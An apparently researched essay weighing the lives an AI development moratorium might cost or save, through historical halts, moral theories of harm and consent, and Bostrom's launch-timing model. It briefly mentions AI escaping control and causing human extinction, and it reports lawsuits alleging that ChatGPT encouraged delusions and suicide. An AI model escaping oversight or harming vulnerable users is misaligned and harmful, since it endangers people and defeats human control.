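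If AI is causing the job losses, a halt to new models would slow the losses but not stop them, because employers are still adopting existing models. A halt would do more for people whose work only a future model could take over, because it would give them more time to retrain and governments more time to prepare support. It would also hold back any income gains from future models.

### Cyberattacks and harm to chatbot users

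By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has changed little, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled.

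A halt to new models would give programmers much-needed time to catch up on fixing security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, in which 217 had a fix and another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers. But attackers would keep the models they have, including those that anyone can download, and defenders would go without better tools for writing repairs. A halt therefore helps most if the next models would be better at attack than at defence, and nobody can establish that in advance.

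Most of the evidence so far of harm to chatbot users consists of accusations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users. Courts can decide these cases without waiting for better models, and banning better models would not protect people who use the existing ones. A badly written moratorium could make things worse by preventing companies from replacing a faulty model with a safer one. Age checks, limits on how chatbots respond to people in crisis, and liability for harm would address the problem more directly.

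| Harm | Effect of halting new models | Effect of halting use |
|---|---|---|
| **Job losses** | Slower, mainly after the first few years | Large, but incomes would suffer too |
| **Cyberattacks** | More time for repairs, no loss of existing tools to attackers | Small, because attackers would ignore the rule |
| **Harm to chatbot users** | Little or none | Large, though people whom chatbots help would also lose them |

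The largest near-term harm that a halt to new models might avert is therefore an AI escaping control and killing people now alive, which current models have not done.

### Measured, modelled and conjectured

Some estimates of these effects come from counts or tests, some from calculations whose assumptions others can check, and the rest from informed guesses.

| | What a halt to new models might cost | What it might avert |
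|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | Further gains like those in Phase I trials and simulated diagnosis | A growing number of software flaws |
| **Modelled** | Laboratory projects up to ten times faster, 0.3% of US output from building data centres | A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs against an earlier trend |
| **Conjectured** | A century of medicine in a decade, a cure for ageing | Job losses from future models, worse cyberattacks, human extinction |

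The measurements in the top row describe current AI models, and using them to predict what a halt would change is still guesswork. The effects that could involve billions of people, on both sides, are all in the bottom row.

We should have evidence on one of the medical guesses within a few years. About 56 AI-discovered programmes were in Phase II in early 2026. If AI has not made drugs more likely to work, around 22 should succeed, in line with the past success rate of 40%. If 34 succeed, that will be strong evidence that AI has become better at choosing what to treat, and delay will look more harmful than it does now.

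## What past halts to a technology cost and saved

Governments and scientists have halted or delayed other technologies, and economists have estimated how many people died as a result. These estimates test the claim that a halt has measurable victims. Other cases test Barnett's claim that there is no clear precedent in which general caution proved right.

### Germany's reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within months Germany decided to close eight of its 17 reactors immediately and the rest by the end of 2022. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), the government carried out no cost-benefit assessment first.

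Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used a machine-learning model trained on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The phase-out cost an estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from the extra fossil fuels killed people. Deschênes (2022), in *Out of phase*, adds that this pattern lasted until at least 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

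An earlier version of the study, which the Toulouse School of Economics describes, estimated the deaths at 1,100 a year within Germany and the total cost at about $12 billion a year. Closing the reactors lowered the risk of accidents and reduced the waste to store. These benefits were worth about $160 million a year, at $3 for each megawatt-hour not generated, so they would have had to be 75 times larger to match the costs. Even if the true cost was near the bottom of the later range, they would have had to be about 20 times larger.

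The main criticism concerns the hypothetical scenario in which Germany kept its reactors. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) calls it "revisionist history" to claim that emissions would have fallen further if Germany had closed coal plants instead of reactors. The criticism has some force, because Germany might have built fewer wind farms if it had kept all its reactors.

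Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, instead compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power, chosen to match Germany before the phase-out. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels then exceeded those of the synthetic Germany for several years, but the gap began to narrow in 2017 and had vanished by 2023 as renewables grew. They note that Renuart and Li, who applied the same method to total emissions up to 2019, found no such narrowing. If the gap did close, the phase-out stopped affecting yearly emissions after little more than a decade, though the deaths in the meantime cannot be reversed.

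The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates a much higher toll of 24,000 premature deaths. It assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the 800 terawatt-hours of lost nuclear power. Its estimate works out to 30 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with about 21 in the early version of the academic study, so most of the difference in the totals comes from counting more years and more reactors.

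### Cold winters and hot summers in Japan

Japan had taken all its nuclear reactors off the grid by May 2012. They had supplied about 30% of its electricity. Two teams of economists studied what happened when people had to use less power.

In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions of Japan where electricity prices rose by different amounts after the Fukushima accident led the country to halt nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. At the same rate, the whole country would have had about 4,600. They concluded that the halt had killed more people than the accident.

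He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, studied the Japanese government's campaigns to save electricity. Officials asked some regions to cut summer use by as much as 15%, and urged households to set air conditioners at 28°C or use fans. The targets depended largely on how much nuclear power a region had used, so Tokyo's was high in 2011 and Okinawa had none. He and Tanaka compared deaths at extreme temperatures across regions and years, and estimated that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning in the heat.

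Neidell and colleagues had found no effect of prices on deaths from heat. The two results are compatible, because He and Tanaka find that higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use and that persuasion and social pressure account for most of the rest. But the role of persuasion makes it harder to blame the deaths on the halt alone, since the government could have closed the reactors and still told people to keep cool on the hottest days. The tsunami had also destroyed some of Japan's generating capacity, so there would have been some shortage even without the halt.

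### A crop that farmers never planted

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) examined India's failure to approve the crop, using a model that includes the option value of waiting. They calculated that the delay made sense only if the government believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* reports their estimate that the delay led to the loss of 1,424,000 life years in India since 2002, including years lived with blindness or illness. If a child's death counts as 60 lost years, that equals about 24,000 deaths.

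The estimate depends on when the rice would have been ready. According to Scientific American, only the approval process delayed it. The anthropologists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the plants themselves were a problem, because they yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine trials. In 2017 Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported that the plants were stunted when they bred the trait into a popular Indian variety. Wesseler and Zilberman, in *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?* (2016), answered their critics and still concluded that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. However, breeders had no version with plenty of beta-carotene until 2005. If farmers could have planted a good variety only from 2008, the estimated loss falls by roughly half.

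### Thalidomide and the law that followed

Thalidomide is a counterexample to Barnett's claim. In September 1960 the Merrell company asked the FDA to approve the sedative, which was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety too weak and repeatedly asked for more. After British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, she also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

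Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, perhaps half of them in West Germany, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the FDA withheld approval. Americans were having about four times as many babies as West Germans, so sales on the German scale would have harmed many thousands of children. That comparison overstates what Kelsey prevented, because German pharmacies sold the drug without a prescription for four years, whereas she withheld approval for only about a year before its dangers became known. But the delay did patients very little harm, since they could take other sedatives.

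Kelsey applied a rule that every new drug needed evidence of safety, and the rule protected against birth defects that nobody at the agency had foreseen. This is a clear example of caution that proved right, but Barnett could fairly reply that Kelsey stopped one product, not all drug research. The case therefore supports testing before release much more than it supports a moratorium.

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove that new drugs work, although Kelsey had needed only the older safety requirement to block thalidomide. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used trends from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell by more than half, and he found little sign that the remaining drugs were more effective. He estimated that the net loss to patients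 was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drugs.

Some of the fall might have happened without the law, because other things also changed in the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation probably explains part of the American decline, but far from all of it.

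Another way to estimate what patients lost by waiting is to look at drugs already sold abroad. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Safer drugs of the same type did prevent deaths after heart attacks, so American patients lost something by waiting for those, but not by waiting for practolol.

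Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) compared the harm from delaying good drugs with the harm from approving unsafe ones. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. The study estimated that the faster decisions saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life years, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This is good evidence that the old reviews were too slow, but it doesn't count against testing, because these drugs had already been through trials.

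### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from animal viruses might escape and spread cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. US authorities issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, after the feared harms had failed to appear.

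The pause itself lasted about seven months. The rules that followed were more of a burden, and in 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech avoided the restrictions by building the gene chemically, and its human insulin reached American patients in 1982. Diabetics had insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime, so the delay probably caused few deaths, if any.

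No one knows of a life that the pause saved either. Asilomar therefore does not refute Barnett, although defenders of an AI pause often cite it. It does show that researchers can stop, agree on rules and start again, which counts against the fear that every pause becomes permanent. The Asilomar researchers had strong reasons to cooperate, because they were a small group and most of them depended on public grants.

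The pause in pathogen research is closer to the dispute about AI. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch. The pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017 with a new review process.

Nobody has shown that this pause saved any lives or caused any deaths, and experts disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory doing such work on influenza had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who ran experiments of this kind, estimated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is over three million times higher than his. Three years without a pandemic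 from the paused projects cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides would have expected that result.

### Who was harmed, and who could have known

| Halt or delay | Victims, or people spared | Was the effect foreseeable? | Did the technology exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German reactors** | Counted, not named | Yes, because coal smoke was a known killer | Yes, in daily use |
| **Japanese reactors** | Counted, not named | Partly | Yes, in daily use |
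| **Golden Rice** | Counted, not named | Yes, if the crop worked | Yes, but breeders had not finished it |
| **Slow drug approval** | Mostly counted | In general, but not for each drug | Often, on sale abroad |
| **Thalidomide** | Those spared counted, those harmed abroad named | The need for evidence, but not the birth defects | Yes, on sale abroad |
| **Recombinant DNA** | None known | No | Yes, but it was very new |
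| **Pathogen research** | None known | Disputed | Yes, in a few laboratories |

No one can identify most of the people who died because of the costly halts. A German doctor can tell that a patient died of lung disease, but not that the patient would have lived if a particular reactor had stayed open. The Toulouse School of Economics argues that such scattered deaths influence politicians much less than one visible disaster does, and that the German government would probably have made the same decision even if it had seen the figures. Whether it should matter morally that the victims can't be identified is a separate question.

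### Why the cases say little about AI

Estimates of the losses from a halt are most reliable when it took away something people already used. Engineers know how much electricity a reactor produces, and doctors know roughly how many people coal smoke kills. Withdrawing the AI tools that hospitals already have would resemble Germany's reactor closures. Halting new models would be more like the delay of Golden Rice, but the losses would be harder to estimate, because nobody can test a cure that a future model might discover, whereas breeders already had a plant to test.

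The cases where caution succeeded are just as hard to apply to AI. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because it affected some children and not others, and companies could then stop selling it, but no one could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. People feared epidemics from recombinant DNA and altered viruses, but none of these cases carried a comparable risk of extinction.

The upper limit for lives lost to a one-year delay in AI, 62 million, is also about 8,000 times the highest annual figure in the German and Japanese studies, 7,710. A halt that caused 7,710 deaths a year would break even if each year of it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in a million. Neither Barnett, citing the German or Japanese deaths, nor his opponents, citing the small losses from Asilomar, can therefore show how harmful an AI moratorium would be.

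The cases are more useful for designing a halt than for deciding whether to have one. Japan lost many lives because it shut down a large part of its electricity supply before it had a replacement, then asked people to go without cooling. The biologists of 1974 stopped only the experiments that worried them most and met within months to decide how to resume. A government that halted new AI models could similarly leave existing medical tools in use and set a date for reviewing the evidence.

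## Whether a moratorium harms anyone or only withholds a benefit

Suppose a government halts AI development, and a patient then dies of a cancer that the next models would have helped cure. One could say that the government harmed her, or that the cancer killed her and the government only withheld a benefit. Barnett, who justifies faster AI largely by its benefits to people alive today, argued about this with another commenter in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper.

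Barnett wrote that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical advances. If someone blocked a cure for his cancer and he died of it, he would consider himself harmed, even if they called it a forgone benefit. His critic replied that nobody sues a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered a cure, or an agency that refused to fund the research. A patient may be angry with either, the critic argued, but would sue only someone like a factory owner whose chemicals caused the cancer.

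Barnett answered that a scientist who retires merely declines to help, whereas a pause blocks progress by force. Someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and Barnett thinks a government that forces AI companies to stop does harm in the same way. The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that the harm depends on force, since a surgeon who walks out mid-operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not, in the critic's view, the patients the scientist might have cured.

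Barnett accepted that he could not sue the policymakers, though he did not see why that mattered. The critic admitted that anyone who dies is harmed, but restated the claim to say that the disease is responsible for the death, not the people who slowed research. On this view, the phrase "grave harm" puts an unfair burden on supporters of regulation, because a policy that harms people needs a stronger justification than one that fails to help them. The critic objected less to saying that regulation has a cost in lives, and noted that Bostrom uses the word "cost", though even that word implies that rapid development is the default.

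The law supports the critic less than the examples suggest. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a bartender refused to let a man call the police about a threat across the street, where a gunman then killed someone. A California appeals court held that the bar could be liable. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), however, terminally ill patients lost their claim to a right to drugs that had passed only Phase I trials. They compared the FDA to someone who prevents a rescue, but the court answered that nobody had shown the drugs to be safe, let alone necessary to save life. The evidence is even weaker for a cure that a future AI model might discover.

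### Worse off than one would have been

Barnett's position fits what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An act harms a person if that person would have been better off had nobody performed it. The size of the harm is

value of the person's life without the act − value of the person's life with it.

If a cancer patient would have lived 30 more good years without the ban, the ban harmed her by the value of those years, even though cancer was the immediate cause of her death.

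Failures to benefit are a problem for the account. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. By the same reasoning, an agency that refuses a grant harms patients, and so does a scientist who retires. Barnett wanted to distinguish them from a government that uses force, but he can't do so with this account.

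A defender of the account can accept that Batman harmed Robin but deny that he did anything wrong, because he owed Robin nothing. This reply is consistent, but it makes "harm" a much weaker accusation. Someone could then agree that a moratorium harms patients and still ask whether it wrongs them.

The account also has trouble when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the United States and China both ban advanced AI, and either ban alone would have delayed the cure by the same amount. Without the American ban, the patient would still have died because of the Chinese one, and vice versa. Neither ban makes her worse off than she would have been without it, so on this account neither harms her, although the two together do.

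One alternative account of harm compares the patient's condition after the act with her condition before it. A ban leaves her as ill as she was, and the disease then makes her worse, which fits the critic's claim about responsibility. But the gunman also leaves the surgeon's patient as ill as before, and the critic agreed that he harms her. Bradley concludes that no account of harm does everything people expect of the concept, and that moral theory would do better without it.

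### Killing, letting die and stopping a rescue

Many philosophers put more weight on how a person contributes to a death. Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), distinguished starting a deadly sequence of events, or keeping it going, from allowing it to run its course. Suppose a driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning. She may leave behind one person who will die without her help, but she may not drive over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be helped.

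An agency's refusal to fund research and a company's voluntary pause are fairly clear cases of allowing people to die. Neither the agency nor the company caused anyone's disease, and each withholds only its own help. The agency may still owe patients something, especially if their taxes have already paid for the research. A ban on private research does not cause the disease either, but it stops other people from helping.

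In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan describes a man who jumps from a burning building and a firefighter who puts a self-standing net below him. McMahan argues that an enemy who removes the net kills the man, but that the firefighter only lets him die if he moves the net to catch two other people. In his view, whether withdrawing aid counts as killing or letting die depends on who provided the aid, whether it was already working, and whether it still needed more effort from the provider. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing a rescue is a separate category, neither killing nor letting die.

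| | Comparative account | Foot's distinction | Does it block someone else's aid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on private research** | Harms those who would have lived longer | Starts no new threat | Yes, but the aid is unfinished |
| **Refusal of public funds** | Harms those who would have lived longer | Allows deaths | No |
| **Voluntary pause** | Harms those who would have lived longer | Allows deaths | No |

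A ban on new AI models resembles an enemy removing a net that someone else has placed under a falling man, because the government interferes with help that others would provide. But the new models have not been built yet, and they may not help. Withdrawing AI tools that hospitals already use would be much closer to removing the net.

Barnett is therefore right that force matters, at least if we consider how people die as well as whether they do. The critic's example of the surgeon who walks out shows that someone can harm a patient without force, but it does not refute him. The surgeon perhaps harms the patient because beginning an operation creates a duty to finish it, and an AI company has made no such commitment to people with cancer.

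But it can be right to stop a rescue. Suppose a driver is rushing a donated heart to a hospital at 150 km/h through a crowded street. The patient may die if a police officer stops the car, but the officer is still right to stop it if the driver would probably hit someone. The surgeon in Barnett's example endangers only the patient on the table, so the comparison leaves out the danger to other people, which is the reason for a moratorium. Barnett could reply that the pedestrians gain nothing from the journey, whereas most people whom AI endangers might also benefit from its cures. This difference is important, but it does not show that those people have agreed to the risk.

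Foot's distinction also applies differently to companies and governments. A company that launches a dangerous AI creates a new threat, so if people die, it has done much more than let them die. A government that permits the launch allows someone else to create the threat, while one that bans it blocks aid. If allowing deaths is easier to justify than blocking aid, this favours permitting the launch, but governments also have a special duty to protect citizens from threats that others create.

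### Victims nobody can name

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause a few more deaths across a state. The girl is an identified life, while the people who would die because of worse hospitals are statistical lives. Later experiments found a similar preference, though a 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found a small average effect.

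The possible victims of a delay are alive now, and many already have a diagnosis. Someone with motor neurone disease will probably die within a few years without a new treatment, though she cannot know that the next AI model would have provided one. If researchers find a cure after a halt ends, people may be able to name nearly everyone who died of the disease in the year before the cure, whereas the victims of Germany's reactor closures can never be identified in this way.

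Even then, someone would have to show that the cure would have come a year earlier without the halt. The victims of an AI that killed everyone would be easy to identify in advance, since they would include every living person, but nobody can say whether the catastrophe will happen.

Whether identification should matter depends partly on how we compare people's claims. On one contractualist view, a policy is wrong if somebody has a stronger complaint against it than anyone has against the alternative. Suppose a patient has a year to live, and the next models have a 10% chance of saving her if there is no pause. A one-year pause would lower everyone else's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Her complaint against the pause is about 20 times as strong as any one person's complaint against continuing. On this view, the pause is therefore wrong, even if there are only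 a thousand patients like her and the pause would save 41 million lives in expectation.

Few people would accept this result. It would also forbid many ordinary safety rules, because a dying patient often has more to gain from an untested drug than any future patient has to lose from weaker trials. A contractualist can avoid it by judging complaints according to what finally happens to people, but must then say how to count a complaint about a catastrophe that may never occur. A simpler view is that knowing someone's name may explain our sympathy but doesn't make their life worth more. On that view, both Barnett and those who want a moratorium are entitled to count statistical victims.

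### People whom the policy brings into existence

Complaints from people in the far future face a different problem, because AI policy will change who is born. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that careless development now leads to a mildly oppressive world government, and that a woman living under it in 2200 has a life worth living. If today's governments had been more careful, she would never have existed. On the comparative account, their carelessness did not harm her.

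Most people who would be poorer in 2200 because of a moratorium would never have existed without it, so they could not complain that it made them worse off. This non-identity problem removes most person-based complaints about the far future, whether against a moratorium or against continued development. It does not remove complaints from people already alive, or from anyone whose life is so bad that never existing would have been better.

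Suppose a child is conceived in the fifth year of a moratorium and dies of leukaemia in the moratorium's twentieth year, and that faster AI development would have led to a cure by then. Without the moratorium, the parents would almost certainly have had a different child or none, so the moratorium did not harm this child in the sense of making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The longer a moratorium lasts, the smaller the share of people dying for lack of a cure who are harmed by it in this sense, but that is hardly a reason to prolong it.

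Parfit thought a choice can be worse even if it harms nobody. He imagined two medical programmes that would each prevent the same disability in 1,000 children a year. One treats women who are already pregnant. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different children without the disability. Only the first programme makes particular children better off, yet Parfit thought the two equally worthwhile. If he was right, the absence of a complaint from people in 2200 does not show that their welfare is unimportant. This does not answer Barnett's argument that nobody can predict what would improve their welfare.

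### Risking people's lives without asking

If people must consent to the risks imposed on them, the charge of harm applies to those who would launch a dangerous AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver who finds that a bridge has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sensible passenger would refuse.

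The benefit in the taxi example is very small. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death means an expected loss of about 146 days, far more than the five minutes gained. Bostrom instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the risk of death steadily accumulates. This comparison better reflects what people may gain. However, a surgeon asks the patient first, and even the taxi driver behaves better in this respect than a company that launches superintelligence without asking anyone.

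A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that its analysis ignores the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide whether to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision regardless of who ought to make it. He also expects the actual decision about AI to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but in this reply he does not explain what would give anyone the right to act on the result.

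In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent in his paper. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total prohibition, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

In medicine, though, informed consent means the consent of each patient, so nine patients on a ward cannot vote to operate on the tenth. A world vote would be closer to a parliament's authority to impose some risks on everybody, such as those from aircraft flying over houses. It could make a launch more legitimate, even though not everyone had chosen it. Voters would also be hard to inform, because experts disagree widely about the risk.

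The main reply to Häggström is that delay lacks consent too. A dying patient has not agreed to wait for ten more years of safety research. Neither policy can have everyone's agreement, so if each person had a veto, both a launch and a moratorium would be forbidden. Consent counts more heavily against a launch only if creating a new danger requires permission more than leaving people exposed to disease does. This is Foot's distinction again, and many people accept it. But a moratorium does more than leave people exposed, because it also stops patients from accepting help that companies are willing to give.

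In another online exchange, someone asked who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. A supporter of acceleration replied that, as a consequentialist, they did not find the distinction between causing and allowing harm very compelling. That answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it cannot also say that blocking a cure by force is worse in itself than declining to pay for one.

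Averages can also hide what one person does to another. A commenter on Bostrom's paper considered its simplest model, in which people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if they survive. Suppose that a procedure would kill 97% of people now and give the other 3% those 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

so the model would approve. The commenter accepted that Bostrom himself would not, nor would he recommend a 97% risk of killing everybody. The example shows that a gain in average life expectancy does not by itself entitle anyone to impose a risk. A gamble in which everyone lives or dies together is less unfair than this procedure, but it still needs some justification to those who would have refused it.

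### What people say about the pace of AI

Polls suggest that a world vote might well go against rapid AI development, although their questions do not quite address this. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. A Future of Life Institute poll the same year found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. The institute campaigns for a moratorium, so its poll's wording calls for some caution, but Gallup's result also suggests that most Americans would accept slower development.

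Opinion outside the United States is less one-sided. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

None of these polls included a question about accepting a stated risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing. Häggström predicts that most people would respond to such a bargain with disbelief and would not accept even a 1% risk. There is some evidence that people want long lives less than Bostrom's models assume. In a 2013 Pew survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want medical treatments that let them live to 120, and 38% said they would, though such treatments are easier to turn down in a survey than when a doctor offers them.

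Bostrom says people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they may misjudge the risk, misunderstand what would be good for them, or give socially acceptable answers. They may also care about others, so an old person with a beloved grandchild might prefer a slower pace. Häggström thinks that overriding people's preferences because they are confused would be paternalism, and that a large risk of killing everyone makes this a bad time for it. The same objection applies to a government that refuses a dying volunteer an experimental treatment, but the volunteer risks only their own life.

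### What depends on the word "harm"

A consequentialist gives very little weight to whether a moratorium harms people or only withholds a benefit from them. If a moratorium results in 18.6 million more deaths, they count the same whether the government harmed those people or failed to benefit them. The same is true of deaths from AI. A consequentialist compares policies by how many people would die under each, how much life they would lose, and what else would happen.

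Others think causing a death is worse than allowing one, so whether a moratorium counts as harming people can change their decision. Suppose, for illustration, that they give a death ten times as much weight if someone causes it. For a consequentialist, the one-year pause with 18.6 million extra deaths breaks even if it reduces risk by 0.23 percentage points.

| What counts as causing death | Break-even risk reduction |
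|---|---|
| **Neither the pause nor the launch** | 0.23 points |
| **Only the launch** | 0.023 points |
| **Only the pause** | 2.3 points |
| **Both** | 0.23 points |

Whether a moratorium is described as harming people or as withholding a benefit can therefore change the benefit needed to justify a pause by a factor of 100. This is why the critic objected so strongly to the term "grave harm" and Barnett would not give it up. But if blocking a cure and launching a dangerous AI both count as causing death, the extra weight given to causing death applies to both and cancels out. For the term to support his case, Barnett would have to show that stopping a rescue is worse than endangering people without their consent.

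## How long to wait when both delay and launch can kill

A government that accepts some delay still has to decide when to stop waiting. In the most detailed attempt at an answer, Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either kills everyone at once or greatly lengthens everyone's life. He looks for the launch date that gives people alive now the most remaining years on average.

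### Now or never

Suppose first that the only options are to launch today or never. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, against 40 without one, assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years in expectation when

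(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

These limits leave out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower, so they do not justify a government launching at a risk of 96%.

### The best date

In the next version of the model, safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to wait is

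t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)].

Here t* is the number of years to wait and ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that a launch today would kill everyone is p<sub>0</sub>. The yearly death rate is m<sub>0</sub> before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> after a successful one, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The speed of safety progress is r. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of 0.105. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

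If the risk falls by 10% a year, that expression equals 5.37 × p<sub>0</sub>. An initial risk of 5% gives 0.27, so there is no reason to wait. A risk of 20% gives 1.07 and a wait of about eight months, and a risk of 50% gives 2.68 and a wait of about 9.4 years. In the last two cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

Under the formula, waiting another year is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe falls by more than the share of people who die during the year and would have survived the launch. At a risk of 20%, a year's research lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points. Of the 2.5% of people who die that year, 80% would have survived the launch, which is a loss of 2 points. The extra year that people live before the launch offsets a little of that loss, so waiting is only just worthwhile.

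Very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is under two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

### A death rate three times too high

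A yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. Bostrom chose the higher rate because a constant risk of 1/40 gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. He does not try the lower rate, but using it in his formula, with an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years.

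The lower rate is not exact either. If it stayed at 0.76% forever, people would have 130 years left on average, but most people have a low risk of death now and a much higher one later. A rough compromise is to start at 0.76% and raise the rate by 3.7% a year, which brings the average remaining life back to 40 years. The best wait is then about eight years.

| Yearly death rate before launch | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
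|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5%, constant (Bostrom)** | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **0.76%, constant** | No wait | 11 years | 20 years |
| **0.76% at first, then rising** | No wait | 8 years | 15 years |

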